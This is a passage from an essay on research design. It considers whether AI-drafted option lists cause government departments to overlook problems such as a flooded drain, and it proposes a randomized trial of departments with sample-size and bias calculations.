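Like the candle, the drain may appear in only a few drafts. If it appears in one draft in ten, a department that asks for a single draft has a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Asking for ten drafts and reading them all raises that chance to about 65 per cent, assuming the drafts are independent.

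Both of these studies measured how similar ideas were, not whether a problem was missing from them. Fifty cities could receive identical lists that all include the drain. Kim and colleagues' comparison of reviewers is more useful here because it measured whether reviewers raised the same problems. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms were essentially the same in about 21 per cent of pairs from two AI systems and about 3 per cent of pairs from two people.

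Part of that difference arises because the AI systems raised about four criticisms per paper and people about nine. If no criticism matches more than one on the other list, two identical lists of four would score 25 per cent on this measure, and two identical lists of nine would score only 11 per cent. So the people's lists were not quite as different from each other as their 3 per cent score makes them look. But the AI systems' 21 per cent is close to the maximum for such short lists, so different systems must have been raising largely the same few problems.

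This matters even if AI drafts are better than what people produce alone. Suppose ten departments have the same set of problems, and the staff in each notice half of them, independently of the other departments. The chance that all ten overlook a given problem is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Now suppose all ten use the same AI draft, which contains 80 per cent of the problems, and nobody looks for others. Every department discusses more problems than before, but a fifth of the problems don't come up in any department.

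Real drafts would differ somewhat, and some staff would keep searching, so the true figure should be lower. But the example shows how each department could correctly think that AI had improved its list, even though some problems had disappeared from all ten lists.

### Do people's own ideas become more alike?

People who use AI may still contribute ideas of their own, and experiments disagree about whether those ideas become more alike. In the best-known early study, Doshi and Hauser (2024) looked at people doing creative writing with AI help. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports that the help improved individual work but made the whole collection less diverse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a more extreme result from a reanalysis of a toy design experiment, in which 6 per cent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were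 unique, compared with 100 per cent of those produced without it.

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite. More than 800 volunteers thought of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tyre, after seeing examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. Groups that saw many AI examples produced a more diverse set of ideas, though the individual ideas were no more creative. The volunteers saw the AI's ideas as examples and then had to think of their own, rather than asking the AI for an answer.

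The way people use AI may affect how diverse their ideas are. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared several ways of refining an idea with AI, and found that ideas became less diverse when the model made suggestions or led the work, but not in a version based on questions. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Groups that mix people and AI may develop differently from either alone. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, AI agents did better than people at first, but their ideas became less diverse over time, while mixed groups began worse and gradually improved.

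Experiments on design disagree in the same way. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes two of them. In a 2025 experiment by Hou and colleagues, generative AI helped designers get away from their first ideas. In a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, people using an AI image generator became more attached to the examples they had seen and produced fewer ideas.

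All these experiments measured the similarity of ideas except Hou's, which looked mainly at creative performance. None included a documented problem that participants could have overlooked. A more varied set of uses for a tyre is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a department would overlook a problem such as its drain.

### What a government trial can miss

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports an experiment with public-sector staff, about 208 of whom registered an interest in taking part. The researchers randomly assigned some staff to do a task with an AI tool and others to do it without one. Two evaluators scored the document work against criteria the researchers had set in advance.

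This is a reasonable way to find out whether AI helps people write better documents, but it didn't measure which problems people left out. A department's list of priorities could get full marks for accuracy and clarity without mentioning the drain, unless the person who wrote the criteria had already thought of it.

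## How could organizations with and without AI-drafted options be compared?

A researcher could test whether AI drafts keep problems like the flooded street from coming up by following whole departments for a year and recording which of their known problems anybody raises. Suppose 70 public works departments, each in a different city, agree to take part.

In 35 of the departments, an AI system writes the first list of priorities, and the staff then discuss it and remove or add items as they like. In the other 35, the staff write the first list themselves and may consult an AI system only after handing it in. This design is more practical than banning AI from half the departments for a year, and it tests the order that Tufano and colleagues suggested for code review.

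Otherwise, both groups should work under the same conditions, with the same kinds of documents (including the complaint log), the same number of days, and a limit of ten priorities. If the AI system proposed five priorities and the staff wrote fifteen, the staff's list would probably include more problems just because it was longer.

The researchers should also write the prompt. If directors wrote it, nobody could separate their influence from the AI system's own omissions.

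### Why whole departments?

Most workplace trials give AI to some people and not to others. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. About half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. People with Copilot spent less time on email than those without it, but about the same time in meetings.

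Testing whether AI lists keep an issue like the drain from being raised would require a different kind of trial from the Copilot experiment, in which the typical worker had only one close colleague who also had access. If one engineer in a department reads an AI list and her colleagues do not, one of them can still bring up the drain at the next meeting. The researchers also measured how long people spent on different activities but never saw the content of their work, so they could not know what anyone discussed.

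Organizations also respond differently to the same tool. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the experiment, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose. A comparison of two or three departments could therefore show an effect in either direction by chance.

### Choosing the problems

The researchers choose 20 candidate issues for each department before anyone knows which departments will be AI-first. They gather problems from complaints, audits, inspections and incident records, merge duplicates, remove any that somebody has already asked the city to decide, and pick at random from the rest. In the imaginary city, the 43 reports of flooding would count as one problem.

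The timing matters because researchers who knew which group a department was in might unintentionally choose more obscure problems for the AI-first departments. In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) warn that when whole groups, such as hospitals or schools, are assigned by lot, recruiting participants after the draw can cause bias in an unpredictable direction and leave the trial much like an observational study. Choosing candidate issues after departments are assigned carries the same risk.

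Using several kinds of record protects against the faults of any one of them. AI is already changing complaint logs, for example. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales. One resident with an AI assistant can now send six long letters about a hedge, while people on a flooded street may send none. Counting how often a crew had to pump out the street avoids this problem because the count does not depend on who writes letters.

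If a problem on the list is too dangerous to keep private for a year, such as an inspection report's finding that a wall is about to fall on a playground, the researchers should tell the city immediately and choose another problem. They should withhold the rest of the list until the year ends so that it does not influence which problems the staff raise.

### What counts as raising an issue?

The outcome is the share of the 20 issues that emerge within 12 months. An issue emerges when the minutes first show somebody asking for a decision about it. That person may be a resident speaking at a council meeting, and an AI draft is more likely to influence the staff than the residents, so the people coding the minutes should note who raised each issue.

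Two coders read the minutes independently, without knowing which group the department is in. Somebody else first removes any mention of who or what wrote the list. The coders also need written rules for awkward cases:

- A vague phrase such as "localized drainage maintenance" does not count as raising the flooding.
- A problem does not count if it was on the AI draft and the staff crossed it out without asking anyone to decide about it.
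- If a crew repairs the drain without any discussion, the coders record it as solved. Otherwise a department that fixes things quickly would look like one that ignores them.

AI may also have written the minutes. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that staff recorded using Copilot to transcribe or summarize a meeting 234 times, more than for any other task. If somebody spends thirty seconds asking the council to rebuild the drain and an AI summary leaves it out, the coders will wrongly record that nobody raised the issue. AI-first departments may also be more likely to use AI for minutes, and this error would then look like an effect of the AI-drafted lists. Both groups should therefore take minutes in the same way, and the researchers should check a sample against audio recordings.

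### Comparing departments that chose AI with those that did not

The cheapest study would be observational. A researcher could find departments that already let AI write the first list of options and match each with a similar department where staff still write it, much as Crenson matched Gary with East Chicago.

However, the reasons a department adopts AI may also affect what it discusses. An overworked department might adopt AI to save time, but might have overlooked the drain even without AI, so the comparison would make AI look worse than it is. An energetic new director might bring in AI and also ask harder questions at meetings, which would make AI look better than it is.

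Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP 2026) faced this problem when it evaluated its own Copilot trial. Staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues. DWP compared 1,716 licence holders with 2,535 staff who had no licence. After allowing for differences such as grade, age and type of job, it estimated that Copilot saved 11 minutes a day. When it also allowed for interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19 minutes. A researcher who had not asked about interest in AI could not have known how much the estimate depended on it.

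Cities that use AI also tend to be larger. WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026) describes a survey of city and village leaders in Wisconsin. Places whose leaders used AI occasionally or frequently averaged 7,403 residents, and places whose leaders rarely or never used it averaged 2,279. A researcher could match places by size, but a village whose leaders are unusually keen on AI may differ from similar-sized villages in other ways too.

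### Comparing before with after

Another approach is to measure the same departments before and after they adopt AI drafts, and subtract the change over the same period in departments that did not adopt them:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose the share of issues that emerge falls from 45 to 33 per cent among adopters and from 42 to 38 per cent among non-adopters. The estimated effect of adoption is the 12-point fall among adopters minus the 4-point fall among non-adopters, or a fall of 8 percentage points. Differences between the groups that stay the same throughout, such as city size, mostly cancel out.

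Each year needs its own list of candidate issues. If the researcher reused the first year's list, the second year would begin with only the problems that nobody had raised, which are probably the hardest to raise. DWP collected no data from before its trial, so it could not make this kind of comparison. A researcher studying city departments could often reconstruct the earlier year from old complaint logs and minutes.

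The remaining bias comes from anything else that changed when a department adopted AI. If a city dismisses a third of its engineers and buys an AI system to fill the gap, fewer problems may come up because fewer people are looking for them. Several earlier years of data would show whether the two groups were already diverging, but could not reveal a change that happened at the same time as the adoption.

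### Letting a lottery set the date

Random assignment deals with this problem better. All 70 departments agree to adopt AI drafts, and a lottery decides when. In the first year, staff write the first list in every department. In the second year, 35 departments switch to AI drafts, and the other 35 switch a year later. A director's energy or a budget cut cannot influence when a department switches, so these factors should differ between the groups only by chance.

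The researchers would mainly compare the groups in the second year, using the first year to check how alike they were beforehand. They could also run separate lotteries for large and small cities so that each group has a similar mix of city sizes. Hemming and Taljaard are less enthusiastic about randomizing within matched pairs, which they say may help less than people expect.

Departments could instead switch in many small batches, a design called a *stepped wedge*. This can yield more information from a limited number of departments, but Hemming and Taljaard point out that it may require assumptions about trends over time, and may assume that the new method's effect is immediate and constant. These assumptions are unsafe here because staff may search carefully beyond the AI draft in the first month and stop by the tenth, and the AI systems themselves will change. If the outcome takes a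 year to measure, five batches would also take about six years.

Even with randomization, staff would know which group they are in, and if they learn that the study counts neglected problems, they may look harder for them. The researchers can tell staff that the study concerns how departments set priorities and explain the rest at the end. Departments might also drop out, or staff in the group without AI-drafted options might use AI privately, which would make the groups less different.

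### How many departments would it take?

Suppose 40 per cent of candidate issues emerge in staff-first departments and 30 per cent in AI-first ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. Suppose also that researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual two-sided test, which has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

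If every issue were independent of the others, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

issues. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent test and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The terms in square brackets measure how much the outcomes vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of issues the researchers need.

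The issues are not independent, because 20 problems in one department share a director, a budget and a council. If the director cuts every meeting short, all of them suffer. The *intra-cluster correlation* measures how alike outcomes within one department are, from 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes in different departments to 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.05, the researchers must multiply the number of issues by

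1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

which statisticians call the *design effect*. Each group then needs about 353 × 1.95 ≈ 688 issues. At 20 per department, that means 35 departments in each group, or 70 altogether.

The correlation of 0.05 is also a guess. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care*, the plan for another workplace trial, took a value of 0.037 from a study of Italian public servants. Using that value here would reduce the number of departments needed per group to 31, although the Italian study measured something quite different. A correlation of 0.10 would raise the number to 52.

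Adding more issues per department helps only a little. With 40 issues instead of 20, each group would still need 27 departments, and no number of issues could reduce that below 18. The simple design effect also assumes that every department has the same number of issues, as *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* explains. If some have only eight suitable problems and others have thirty, Hemming and Taljaard advise adding 25 per cent more clusters, which here would mean 44 departments in each group.

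### When staff-first departments use AI anyway

An engineer in a staff-first department who has to write ten priorities by Friday can ask a chatbot at home. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025 and found that individual use had run well ahead of official adoption:

| | Workers who had used generative AI at work | Workers who said their organization had adopted AI |
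|---|---|---|
| UK | 55% | 36% |
| US | 70% | 32% |
| EU countries in the survey | 65% | 19% |

The researchers recruited people through a paid online survey site, so the sample may be more comfortable with technology than public workers generally. Most of the users wrote emails with AI, which is very different from asking it what the city should do about its drains. But the survey is more than a year old, and use had been rising quickly, so it may be higher now.

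Suppose 40 per cent of the staff-first departments privately start from an AI draft. Their average share of emerging issues becomes

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 36 per cent

so the gap between the groups falls from 10 points to 6. Each group now needs about 94 departments instead of 35. If a fifth of the AI-first departments also threw the draft away and started again, the gap would fall to 4 points and each group would need about 215.

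The second kind of departure is also likely. In the Copilot experiment, the average worker with a licence used it in 41 per cent of weeks, and firm averages ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. Some workers in the comparison group also obtained licences, and anyone could have used other AI tools such as ChatGPT.

Dillon and colleagues therefore estimated the effect in two ways. Assignment to the Copilot group reduced time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week, counting both people who used the tool and people who didn't. For those who became regular users because of their assignment, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours a week.

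The same method works for the drain. If every AI-first department and 40 per cent of the staff-first ones started from an AI draft, the lottery changed the behaviour of 60 per cent of departments. Dividing the 6-point gap by 0.6 gives an effect of 10 points in those departments. This assumes that the lottery affects the issues only by changing who writes the first list. It also requires an accurate count of private AI use, so the researchers should ask about it anonymously. The correction does not restore the lost precision, so the study would still need about 94 departments per group.

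### Could anyone run it?

The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* provided 20,000 licences, but to staff in only 12 organizations. A trial that split these organizations into two groups of six, with 20 issues in each organization, could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 40 to about 18 per cent. Researchers could instead randomize teams within the 12 organizations, if each team sets its own priorities and keeps its own minutes. But teams in the same building are more likely than separate organizations to hear about each other's lists.

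Few government pilots have used lotteries in a way that would help here. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70 per cent of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and about 30 per cent to a random sample of staff. It could have compared the random sample with similar staff who were not drawn, but it did not design its evaluation to do so. It did interview six colleagues without licences, partly to ask whether other people's use of Copilot had affected them. A study of AI drafts could similarly ask staff-first departments whether neighbouring cities' use of them had affected their work.

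In Australia's government trial, agencies started at different stages, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. This resembles a staggered introduction, but participants nominated themselves and start dates were not randomly assigned. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* reports a randomized trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, in which 143 staff did document comprehension and data analysis tasks. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and a study of issues that never arise should do the same.

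Whole organizations sometimes agree to be assigned by lottery. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 startups, compared with the 70 departments in the example. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a trial in Kenya that randomized business owners' access to an AI adviser. Small businesses can agree more easily because one person often decides for the whole organization, while a city department would need approval from its director and probably its lawyers.

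A city assigned to go without AI would also have to be willing to wait for it. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly gave an AI assistant to 2,895 new customer service agents but not to 3,045 others. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that the experiment lasted four weeks and that all the agents got the assistant the next day. In the Copilot experiment, most firms kept to the random assignment for about six months, but five left early, and two more agreed to take part but never assigned licences at random. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time, so most of its staff would have gone without anyway. A city that can buy as many licences as it likes has less reason to wait.

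A cheaper first step would be to test individuals on invented cases. *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector* describes a planned experiment in which Australian public servants do four fictional policy tasks, two with AI and two without. Researchers could plant problems in the case files and count how many each person raises. This would not show what a department would discuss. But if people missed no more problems with an AI draft than without one, a year-long study of 70 departments would be harder to justify.

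### If few departments without AI remain

In the Wisconsin survey, 13 per cent of leaders said they did not use AI and 21 per cent rarely used it. Only 92 of 579 cities and villages replied, so the two groups total about 31 places, fewer than the 35 the example needs for one side of the comparison. Some of the places that did not reply certainly belong in these groups too, but the number will probably shrink.

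People who are used to AI may also refuse to work without it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, paid software developers to do their tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The results therefore left out many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most.

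Departments could not hold back candidate issues in this way, because the researchers choose the issues beforehand. But the departments most attached to AI might refuse to join. They should be less likely to refuse if staff-first departments are allowed to use AI after handing in their own list.

According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, every firm in the startup experiment received access to leading AI models and technical training. The lottery decided only which firms also saw case studies of how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, and those firms found 44 per cent more uses for AI. Researchers can still learn how different ways of using AI affect organizations after all of them have it, but not how those organizations would have behaved if AI did not exist.

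### If everyone relies on the same models

Suppose all 35 AI-first departments use one system, and it rarely suggests anything underground. Because the study would have tested only one system, a statistically significant gap would be good evidence about that system but weak evidence about AI drafts in general.

The researchers could assign five systems to departments by lot, with seven departments using each, and report the results for each system separately. Seven departments are too few to measure one system's effect precisely, but enough to show whether a single system was responsible for most of the gap. This is only a partial remedy, because different systems may leave out much the same problems, as they did in Kim and colleagues' comparison of scientific reviewers.

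Shared models can also influence staff-first departments where no one uses them directly. An engineer may take her priorities from a consultant's report or a neighbouring city's plan, and an AI system may have drafted either one. The two groups would then overlook the same problems, and the study would find no difference between them.

To look for a change that affected both groups, the researchers could apply the same rules to complaint logs and minutes from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and calculate what share of issues emerged then. If the share was 40 per cent in 2019 and is now 30 per cent in both groups, shared models are one possible reason. Budgets, councils and record-keeping have also changed since 2019, so this comparison provides much weaker evidence than the lottery.

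### Problems that both groups miss

Even if the example's figures are right, most candidate issues do not emerge in either group. A typical staff-first department raises 8 of its 20 issues, and a typical AI-first department raises 6. The AI draft accounts for 2 of the 14 issues that the AI-first department does not raise, and the comparison cannot explain why the other 12 do not emerge.

When the year ends, the researchers can give every department its full list and see what the staff take up over the next few months. If the staff immediately ask the council to rebuild the drain, they had probably overlooked or forgotten it. If they read about the drain and still do nothing, they may have better uses for the money, or something else may be holding them back. The researchers can also check whether departments outside the study have raised similar flooding. If many have, the drain looks more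 like a nonissue, even though neither group in the study raised it.

This will miss problems that appear in no record. Before the study begins, an experienced foreman could walk round a few of the cities with the researchers to look for some of them.

### Problems that deserve to drop out

An AI draft could be useful because it leaves things out. If the two missing issues in each department are a faded sign and a squeaky gate, the staff have lost nothing important and may have had more time to deal with the drain.

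To allow for this, outside engineers and a group of residents should each grade the seriousness of every candidate issue before the lottery. The two groups may disagree, for example if residents care more about a dark footpath than engineers do, so the researchers should report the results under both sets of grades rather than decide who is right. They should also record serious problems that departments raise from outside the list of 20, since AI drafts may bring up new problems as well as leave some out.

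Looking only at serious issues requires a larger study. Suppose 8 of the 20 issues are serious, and 60 per cent of these emerge in staff-first departments but only 50 per cent in AI-first ones. Detecting that difference would take about 65 departments in each group. With 35 in each, the researchers could still report the figure for serious issues, but it would probably be too imprecise to show whether the groups differ.

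### Tracing why an issue stayed silent

The researchers can keep every version of every list. They can also have the AI system write a list for each staff-first department, using the same prompt and the same kinds of documents, and keep it sealed until the year ends. They will then know, for both groups, which issues an AI draft included or would have included.

Suppose the draft includes 4 of the 20 candidate issues in a typical department. The results might look like this:

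| | Issues raised out of the 4 on the draft | Issues raised out of the 16 not on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-first, draft locked away | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| AI-first, staff see the draft | 4 | 2 | 6 |

In this example, seeing the draft helped one issue emerge and kept three others from emerging. Because the lottery determined who saw it, the fall from 5 to 2 would be good evidence that staff searched less once they had a list. If the number had stayed at 5, the draft would not have discouraged anyone from raising other problems.

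Interviews can help explain individual cases. After the year ends, but before departments receive their full lists, the interviewers ask staff in both groups which problems they did not get round to. After hearing the answers, they describe a few of the issues that nobody raised. For the drain, they ask the engineer whether she knew about the flooding, whether she thought of proposing a new pipe, and what she expected to happen if she did. Her answers may help show whether she kept silent for one of the reasons described earlier, such as low priority or fear, or had not thought of the pipe.

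People don't always accurately report why they left an option out. An engineer who forgot the drain may say she rejected it as too expensive, because that sounds better. Interviewers should ask for notes or emails from the time, and staff should vote anonymously on a list that mixes the unraised issues with other possible projects.

### Which results would count against suppression?

The researchers should write down before the lottery which results would count against the idea that AI drafts keep issues from arising. Otherwise they could interpret almost any outcome as support for it. If fewer issues emerged, they could say that AI had suppressed the others, and if just as many emerged, they could say that it had suppressed problems nobody had documented.

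The clearest evidence against suppression would be that at least as many serious issues emerge in AI-first departments as in the others, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out an important fall. Seventy departments in total may be too few. If 40 per cent of the issues emerged in each group, the margin would be about 7 percentage points either way, so a fall of 5 points would still be possible. Ruling that out would take about 72 departments per group, even if nobody used AI privately.

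If fewer issues emerge in AI-first departments, but both the engineers and the residents graded nearly all the missing ones as trivial, the drafts are helping staff set priorities. The same is true if staff knew about the missing problems and ranked them low in the anonymous vote. But a year of reading AI lists could have changed what staff consider important, so the researchers should check how staff-first departments rank similar problems. They should treat the low ranking as evidence against suppression only if the two groups agree.

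The researchers can also use the locked-away drafts to compare issues that were on the AI draft with issues that were not. If the fall is just as large for both groups, the draft's omissions cannot be the main cause, and the researchers would have to look for something else about AI-first departments, such as shorter meetings.
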